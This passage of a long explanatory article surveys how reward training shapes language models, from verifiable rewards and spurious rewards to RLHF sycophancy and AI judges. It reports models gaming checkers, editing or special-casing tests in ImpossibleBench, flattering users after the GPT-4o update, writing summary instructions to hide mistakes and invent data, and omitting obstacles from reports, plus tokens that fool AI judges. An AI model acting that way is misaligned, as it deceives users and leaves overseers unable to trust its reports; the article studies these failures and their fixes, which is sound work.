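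Rewrites helped more when the researchers trained a model from scratch. Next-token training on rewrites alone raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7 but hardly changed quality. When a judge chose between the rewrite and the new model's attempt, the safety score was 97.5, and the new model's win rate on quality against the original Llama model rose from 1.3% to 32.4%. The new model still trained with the next-token loss, on whichever continuation the judge chose.

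The method takes a lot of compute. Comparing every pair among 16 attempts takes 120 judgments, or almost one for each of the 128 tokens in a continuation. Comparing all the attempts with a single reference text takes less compute but gave worse results. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than next-token training, but argue that it will be worthwhile once developers run out of new text and more next-token training stops helping.

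The same paper describes a method closer to Li and colleagues'. A stronger model inserts thoughts into ordinary text, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learns to imitate them. The Llama model then writes its own thoughts and continuations, and a judge rewards continuations that match the original text. After post-training on mathematics, the model averaged 38% on five reasoning tests, compared with 12% for a model that went straight to post-training. Imitating the stronger model's thoughts accounted for much of the gain. Because the reward depends on matching the original text, this method can't correct false claims in that text either.

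Self-Improving Pretraining could correct a false claim in the original text, but the published experiments don't fully test this. The instructions for the factual accuracy judge say to assume that the human continuation is accurate, but also let the judge use general knowledge. If the original page repeats a myth about the Great Wall, the instructions support either a continuation that repeats it or one that denies it. If developers removed the page from the instructions, the judge would have to rely on its own training, and the new model would learn any myth that the judge rated as accurate.

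## Does rewarding correct outcomes teach more than copying did?

Training on checked outcomes makes models much more reliable at tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement is new ability and how much the model had already learned from copying text. In the best-understood experiments, rewards led a model to do almost every time what it had previously done only rarely, which can be as useful as a new skill. But rewards reinforce whatever the checker accepts, including answers that pass without solving the problem.

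### How a checked answer changes the model

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe the most common way to train with verifiable rewards, called group relative policy optimization. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the checker gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

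$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to the earlier question about a train that covers 120 km in 1.5 hours, and they end in 80, 75, 75, 180, 80, 75, 90 and 120. Two give the correct answer, 80, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program makes the tokens in the two correct responses more probable and those in the other six less probable. The answer 75 becomes less likely even though the model gave it most often, regardless of how many web pages contain it.

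The scores depend on how hard the question is for the model:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Score for each correct one | Score for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large boost, while a question that the model always or never answers correctly teaches it nothing.

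The score applies to the whole response, so faulty reasoning that happens to end in 80 is reinforced as much as sound reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding the final answer isn't enough to make that answer depend on the written reasoning, or to make the reasoning point clearly to one answer.

### Do demonstrations memorize and rewards generalize?

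*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison with imitation. It tested an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt explained the new rule. In the second, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It was trained to answer with compass directions such as "north", then tested on answering with turns such as "left".

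The researchers first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, then trained it further with either more demonstrations or rewards, using the same computing power for each. The table shows results under the changed rules, measured by games won in the card task and correct steps in the navigation task.

| Task | Before | After more demonstrations | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
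| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Training on more demonstrations almost destroyed the model's ability to navigate with the new words. This looks similar to a model using sentence patterns as a substitute for the subject, since the demonstrations never required the model to read the rule.

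Later work suggests that the demonstrations were too narrow. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the failure to using the same instructions in every prompt. When the prompts varied and the demonstrations included worked reasoning, imitation matched or beat reward training on the paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations had no long chains of thought. But narrow prompts can't be the whole explanation, because reward training used the same fixed rule and still improved results under the new one. One likely reason is that reward training adjusts the model's own responses, so it tends to overwrite less of what the model can already do.

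Along with the rewards, the model got feedback from a checker on what was wrong with each attempt and could try again. Reward training raised the success rate under the new card rule by 6.0 points with up to ten checks per game, but by only 0.5 points with a single check.

Rewards didn't work without imitation either. When Chu and colleagues skipped the first round of demonstrations, the base model wrote long, rambling responses that the checker couldn't score, and no run improved. Reward training also failed to rescue a model that had already trained on too many demonstrations. This experiment is good evidence against narrow imitation, but it doesn't show that rewards can replace imitation.

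### What happens when the base model gets more tries?

A model that is right only 2% of the time looks as if it can't solve a problem. But if each try is independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k,$$

where $p$ is the chance per try. With $p = 0.02$ and $k = 256$, this comes to 99.4%. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ tries pass@k.

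Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model has a 2% chance of solving each one per try. Reward training raises the chance on the first to 60% but lowers the chance on the second to zero. The average share of problems solved is then as follows:

| Tries per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

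The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one good answer. But the base model can solve more problems with multiple tries, which single-try scores don't show.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reward training, on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 tries. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

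Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The result also held in coding, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many tries both were given. So copying a stronger model extended what the smaller one could solve, while rewarding the smaller model's own answers didn't. This is to be expected, since rewards can't reinforce a step that the model never tries.

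Yue and colleagues describe their finding as a limit of current methods, not of reinforcement learning in general. They leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model, and suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might help.

### A skill that is present but rarely used

The two sides may disagree partly because a model can have a skill that it does not normally show. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, built a task in which they could track this exactly. The model reads a string of 50 binary digits and has to tell whether the number of ones is even or odd (the parity). This is very hard for neural networks to learn in one step, because changing any single digit reverses the answer. The task is easy if the model updates a running answer after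 each digit. For 10110, the running answers are odd, odd, even, odd, odd.

In the training text, a share $p$ of the examples included the running answers, and the rest gave only the final one. With $p = 0.25$, a small transformer trained on more than 10 million examples still did no better than guessing when it picked the most probable token at each step. But it had learned the long method. When the researchers sampled from its probabilities, it wrote out the running answers about 25% of the time and was then right. The other 75% of the time it guessed, so its overall accuracy was

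$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2} = 62.5\%.$$

The next-token loss kept the long method at 25% because that was its share of the text. This is the Canberra and Sydney problem again, but here the model copied the proportions of two methods instead of two answers.

Training on rewards changes the proportions. Suppose the program keeps only the correct responses and trains on those. All of the long responses survive, but only half of the short ones do. The new share of long responses is

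$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

so one round raises 25% to 40%. The odds of a long response double each time. If only 1% of the examples had shown the running answers, the share would pass 39% after six rounds.

$p$ doesn't need to reach 100%, since a response made of the most probable tokens switches to the long method once $p$ passes one third. The model's first token is the first running answer, which here is the first digit. Half of the short examples start with the same token. After that token, the text continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and ends with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$. These probabilities are equal when $p = 1/3$. The trained transformers changed behavior at about the same point, and with rewards they went from guessing to 100% accuracy after a small number of further examples.

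The researchers proved this for a simpler model made of linear predictors. Next-token training followed by reward training learns parity efficiently as long as worked examples aren't exponentially rare, and the number of reward rounds grows only with the logarithm of how rare they are. The theorem also explains why responses get longer during reward training. The program never rewards length itself, but longer responses are more often right.

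Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern when small models learned to multiply five-digit numbers. When 10% or 25% of the text contained worked examples, rewards raised accuracy on the most probable answer from about zero to 100%. The models had already learned the long method from the text, but their most probable answers didn't show it. In the hardest version, with seven-digit numbers and 10% worked examples, the model never learned the long method from the text, so rewards had nothing to reinforce.

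Results were more mixed for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics. The researchers first fine-tuned it on solutions, only 5% of which showed the working. Training with rewards quickly raised its score to that of a model fine-tuned on full solutions, then raised it further, with responses that no longer resembled the examples. The researchers think the model was by then using what it had learned in pretraining. Rewards may still have drawn out knowledge the model already had, but that knowledge didn't come from the demonstrations.

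### How can random rewards help?

If rewards mostly draw out existing habits, they might not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by assigning rewards at random. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

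This is surprising because each response is as likely to get a positive score as a negative one, so the adjustments should average to zero. The researchers attribute the result to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in one step. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.90, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more, so training on random scores strengthens what the model already tends to do. This Qwen model tended to reason in the style of computer code, which worked well on these problems.

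Other researchers explain the gains from random rewards differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that they lead Qwen models to recall stored answers. There is good evidence that the answers were stored. According to Gupta and Joshi, when given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model.

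*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with new calculation problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, but random and incorrect rewards gave small, unstable gains or none. Accurate rewards therefore matter when a model can't rely on memory. But random rewards may bring out more than memorized material. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts of random tokens, and the results differed greatly depending on whether a mathematics instruction came first. The paper proposes using this kind of training to measure what a model can already do.

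These findings affect the wider dispute because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used a Qwen model. Memorized answers could also inflate the base models' scores in Yue and colleagues' comparison, because a model that has stored an answer will probably produce it at some point in 256 tries. Memorization can't explain everything they found, since the pattern also appeared in a Llama model and in coding tasks.

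### Where the dispute stands

The most detailed recent study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), supports parts of both positions. It compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a reward-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems. Reward training raised accuracy on a single try from 10.0% to 19.3%. In a second test, the base model wrote the answers, but its token was replaced with the reward-trained model's wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from reward training.

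Changing a few tokens can redirect a whole response. The combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,500 and nearly twice the base model's 3,200. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to recover 35% of the gain. But inserting "Wait" by fixed rules, to imitate how the trained model stops to check its work, made the base model worse. Reward training apparently taught the model when a check is useful, or at least which word to choose at a particular point.

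The researchers also tried sharpening the base model's probabilities without further training. This recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from rewards on MATH-500 across three models, and gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. If rewards only made the model's most probable answers more likely, sharpening should have produced the same result.

With 256 tries per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's results with many tries therefore understated how useful its choices were, perhaps because it repeated itself too much. Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof that rewards created new ways of reasoning.

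Some evidence suggests that rewards can teach more than copying did. In the test with new calculation problems, the Qwen model trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 tries by its starting version, though a Llama model didn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that rewards can take a model beyond its base version if a curriculum determines the order of the problems. However, 16 tries is far fewer than 256, and no finite number of failures, even 256, can show that a base model has no chance of success.

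Ordinary reward training of small models seems mainly to make rare successes common. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a base model sets a fixed limit on what rewards can achieve.

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. They can't have copied the finished proofs, because there were none to copy. This doesn't tell us how much the rewards contributed, since that would require a comparison with the same models before reward training. But it does show why the difference between new ability and better use of old ability can lose its practical meaning. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance of a complete proof is

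$$0.9^{200} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about one in 1.4 billion. If rewards raise the chance per step to 99%, the model finds the proof about 13% of the time. Every step was already the model's most likely choice, so in one sense the rewards taught it nothing new. Yet no one would ever have seen the base model write the proof.

### When no program can check the answer

*What Broke & Why* recommends that developers make tasks checkable by a fixed program whenever they can, because such a program takes little compute and is harder to exploit with flattery than a model that scores responses. But the guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. For that, developers often use human or AI judges, though they have other options.

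One method is to treat the model's most common answer as correct and reward the answers that match it. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the most common answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When the most common answer is wrong, most of the other wrong answers don't match it, so they still correctly earn nothing.

In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, even though the measured reward kept rising. The model was learning to give its own most common answer, whether or not it was correct. A model that repeats the Great Wall myth three times out of four would soon repeat it every time, since the myth would win nearly every vote.

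A small amount of outside checking prevents much of this. When researchers accepted a majority answer only if a proof of it had passed Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, one model averaged 35.4% on nine tests, compared with 35.6% when they used a full answer key.

Another option is to base the reward on measurements of the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that human text is running out as a source of progress and can't contain discoveries that people haven't made. They want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods. An agent that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate and sleep, and one that teaches a language could learn from exam results. People would still choose and adjust the goals.

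This proposal is appealing because a false but popular claim would eventually lead to bad results, even if web pages repeat it and judges believe it. But heart rates and exam results are also only signs of what people want. For example, a tutor could raise exam scores by drilling old exam questions.

Forecasting is a simple form of learning from real events. The model gives a probability $q$ that something will happen, and the program waits until the outcome $o$ is known, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A common reward is $1 - (q - o)^2$. If the true chance is $p$, the expected reward is

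$$1 - p(1-p) - (q - p)^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. For an event with a 40% chance, a forecast of 40% earns 0.76 on average, a confident "no" earns 0.60 and a confident "yes" earns 0.40. Honest doubt therefore pays. In the museum example, a model rewarded for matching the label earned nothing for writing "probably".

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues tested outcome rewards on questions from a prediction market. Their 14-billion-parameter model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger o1 in accuracy, and its probabilities were much better calibrated.

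Rewards for correct forecasts are slow, because developers must wait for the event, and noisy, because a good forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance will look wrong one time in five. Developers can save time by using past events, but then they must check that neither the model's training text nor the news articles in the prompt reveal the outcome. Forecasting also covers only claims that a future event will settle, which excludes questions such as when an old painting was made.

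### Some wrong rewards do more harm than others

Even where a program can check answers, it makes mistakes. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example when the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Test suites for code more often make the opposite mistake and accept programs that don't work.

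Random mistakes do surprisingly little harm. Suppose the checker accepts a share $a$ of the wrong responses and rejects a share $b$ of the correct ones. A correct response then earns $1 - b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference,

$$J = 1 - a - b,$$

measures how strongly training favors correct responses. As long as it is positive, the model should still learn, only more slowly. In one experiment, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 although the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. A Llama model was less robust, and its training collapsed when they reversed 30%.

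A checker's mistake does much more harm if the model can learn to trigger it. Researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with a checker that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The model may have used the word only rarely at first, but each use earned a reward, so training made it more common. The same process spread the long method in the parity experiment. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they reviewed that a model's ability to find and repeat a mistake matters more than how often the checker makes it.

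### A checker that models learned to game

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weak checker causes models to game it. The task describes several trains and labels each one as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find the rule behind the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A correct rule can be written in many ways, so a simple checker tests only whether the model's rule gives each train the right label. A model can pass this test by listing the labels, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

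To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and tested the same rule again. Renaming breaks a rule that lists trains by name but doesn't affect a rule about red cars. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones.

On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times and the much smaller GPT-5-nano took it 368 times. GPT-5-mini never took it at its lowest reasoning effort but took it more than 80 times at its highest. Shortcuts were most common on the hardest tasks. Models apparently trained without verifiable rewards never took the shortcut, even though they solved fewer tasks.

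That comparison isn't conclusive, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in detail and the models differ in other ways. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, changing only the checker. With the simple checker, the reward for passing it and the reward for finding a real rule rose together until about step 250. After that, only the reward for passing the checker kept rising, and by step 500 the gap between the two was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the checker that used renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

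This is strong evidence that the checker caused the gaming, at least for one model size and one kind of puzzle. Unlike the shortcuts that models learn by copying, this one didn't need to be common in the training text. The model only had to find it occasionally for the reward to make the model use it more often.

### Passing tests that no correct program can pass

Gaming in coding is easier to measure when the tests are deliberately wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2, while the test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed the tests had cheated.

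GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value in the tests was changed to a wrong one, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems with the same kind of change. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, which the researchers had told them not to do. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected value, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

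The researchers then tried several ways to reduce cheating. In the table, the tests contradict themselves, and the strict instructions tell the model to stop and explain if a test looks wrong.

| Change | Model and task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to report the problem and stop | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
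| Option to report the problem and stop | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for all the models, but they also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. They solved more of those tasks when the tests were read-only than when they were hidden. Models couldn't edit the read-only tests, but they could still write code to recognize them.

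These are 2025 models, so the rates are out of date. The study measured what finished models do, not how they learned it, so it can't show that reward training was the cause. But the large effect of the instructions suggests that the models could often tell a bad test from a good one, and passed the bad one anyway unless the prompt gave them another option.

Instructions reduce cheating only while they are in the prompt. To keep a model from learning to cheat, developers have to fix the checker before training, as Helff and colleagues did with the renamed trains. Gupta and Joshi describe similar repairs. Rewriting 18 leaky test suites roughly halved the expected reward for wrong programs, and stronger graders for a set of agent tasks cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. Each repair dealt with particular loopholes, and no method in the survey handled all three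 of random mistakes, consistent mistakes and deliberate gaming.

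## What do human and AI judges reward?

Human and AI judges reward answers that look good to them, which are often better but may also be more agreeable, polished or persuasive. Even a slight preference for these qualities can have a large effect, because training keeps pushing a model toward whatever scores higher. AI judges cost less than people, but appearances can sway them too. Researchers have tried having judges check each step of an answer, having models argue against each other, and training a model to agree with itself. Each method works in some experiments but relies on an assumption that could fail on harder questions.

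### From choices to a reward

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to score a single answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect these choices and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

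$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made.

Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Before reward training, the language model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. When judges compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time because it seems friendlier. The reward model then scores agreement higher by

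$$\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20.$$

Developers usually train for reward with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The best possible result of such training is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty, and so a stronger push toward high rewards. In the example, this multiplies the odds of agreement by $(0.55/0.45)^\beta$.

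| Strength of the push ($\beta$) | Chance that the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The judges were almost evenly split, but the most strongly trained model nearly always agrees with the user.

The same thing can happen without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes $N$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward depended only on agreement, the best of 16 answers would agree with the user whenever at least one of the 16 did, which is 97% of the time. Real rewards also depend on other qualities, so the effect is usually smaller.

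### When does preference training increase sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the exact condition. Let $p$ be the starting model's chance of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Let $M_a$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over its agreeing answers, $M_c$ the average over its correcting answers, and $Z$ the average over all of them. Training then changes the chance of agreement by

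$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_a - M_c)}{Z}.$$

Sycophancy therefore grows when $M_a$ is larger than $M_c$. When optimization is weak, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward. A few very high rewards can matter more than the average when optimization is strong.

For example, suppose every correction earns a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% earn 0, but the other 5% are charming enough to earn 3. Agreement has a much lower average reward, and at $\beta = 1$ training reduces it from 20% to 15%. But at $\beta = 2$ the charming answers become much more common, and agreement rises to 42%. A developer who tested only mild training would expect stronger training to reduce agreement further.

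Training also raises agreement with a particular mistake only slightly if the starting model almost never agrees with it, because $p(1-p)$ is then small. With a starting chance of 1% and the same 55% preference as before, agreement reaches only 2.7% at $\beta = 5$. A model that already answers questions on a subject correctly, whatever the user believes, is therefore less likely to learn to agree with users' mistakes about it.

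Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward gap to the judges. The gap depends on the average log odds that judges choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, which differs slightly from how often they prefer agreement. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine of ten pairs, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The average log odds are then −0.21, so the reward favors correction. This result assumes that the formula fits the judges' choices. If it fits poorly, the gap can have the opposite sign.

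The researchers also tested existing reward models on factual questions. Each prompt included a user's mistake, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The results were similar across datasets and reward models.

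As these reward gaps predicted, increasing $N$ in best-of-N sampling raised sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and lowered it on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, though the answers were written on request and may be more or less appealing than those a model would give on its own. It also shows that RLHF can reduce sycophancy on many questions, since the reward favored the correction on most prompts.

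One possible repair is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues proved that the smallest penalty that prevents any increase is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{M_a}{M_c}$$

when $M_a$ is larger than $M_c$, and zero otherwise. In the Great Wall example this is 0.20, which cancels the judges' preference and keeps agreement at 20%. They did not test this exact penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

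The penalty requires the developer to know which users are wrong and to detect when an answer agrees with them. Detection is difficult because a model can endorse a belief just by choosing which facts to mention. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Judges may favor answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues expect the second cause to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They haven't tested this, but one of the best-known cases of sycophancy involved people rating answers to their own prompts.

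OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were therefore probably only part of the cause.

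Before release, OpenAI's standard tests found no serious problem, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a sycophantic model will do well on both if users like being agreed with.

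OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first public explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a release.

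### Answers that are convincing but wrong

Sycophancy takes advantage of what a judge already believes. A model can also win approval by making a wrong answer hard to detect.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of RLHF on question answering and programming. Human evaluators had only a few minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in question answering and 18 in programming.

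The same researchers also trained models with a reward given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, the model had not been trained to explain itself well, so its explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators marked themselves as unsure. In the first experiment, approval had risen without better answers, so approval was an unreliable sign of correctness in both experiments.

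These were 2024 models, and evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But a 2026 case suggests that the problem persists. OpenAI disclosed six examples of unexpected or concerning behavior alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026). The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* that one of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

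When a task becomes too long for GPT-5.6 Sol to process all at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. During a reinforcement learning run, it began adding instructions to these summaries to hide mistakes from the user. These included instructions to disclose problems only if asked, invent missing historical data, and conceal mismatches between versions of a source. The behavior appeared in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 0.27% of GPT-6 Astra's.

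OpenAI thinks that misleading answers earned higher rewards during training, which encouraged the model to keep misleading from one summary to the next. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found the same general problem, although the rewards in OpenAI's case may not have come from human judges. OpenAI saw the behavior in models during training or testing and found no harm to users.

Leaving out a problem is a simpler way to make work look finished. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The tests didn't measure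 what in the models' training led to the omissions.

Test results like these may not match what happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test measures. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates didn't match those in real use.

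### What sways an AI judge?

One kind of AI judge is a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Another is a general-purpose language model that grades answers according to written instructions. Developers can run such judges on far more text than people could read, including during pretraining.

An AI judge usually sees only what the model being trained has written. If an answer includes a claim that a program was tested, the judge may accept it without running the program. Training can therefore reward the model for describing its work favorably and leaving out anything whose absence the judge wouldn't notice.

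Some AI judges accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a correct reference answer, and a response to grade. Several judges, including large general-purpose models, often marked the response as correct when it was only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers had noticed the problem when a model in training began producing short openings instead of solving problems. Training a judge on these empty responses, marked as wrong, almost eliminated the error, but this works only for tricks the developer already knows about.

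Polished style can also raise a score, as it did when researchers rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia and ran them through educational filters. AI judges can also favor whichever answer comes first. Developers can cancel out this bias by running each comparison twice, once in each order. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, each answer still wins half of the comparisons overall. This method doesn't help with a preference for long answers, because the longer answer is longer in either order. For that, developers have to compare answers of similar length or correct the scores for length.

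### Do detailed marking schemes help?

A rubric, or marking scheme, replaces a general question such as "Which answer is better?" with a list of specific ones. For a medical question, the judge might check whether the answer recommends emergency care, mentions a dangerous drug interaction, and avoids suggesting a particular treatment. A formula then combines the results of these checks into a reward.

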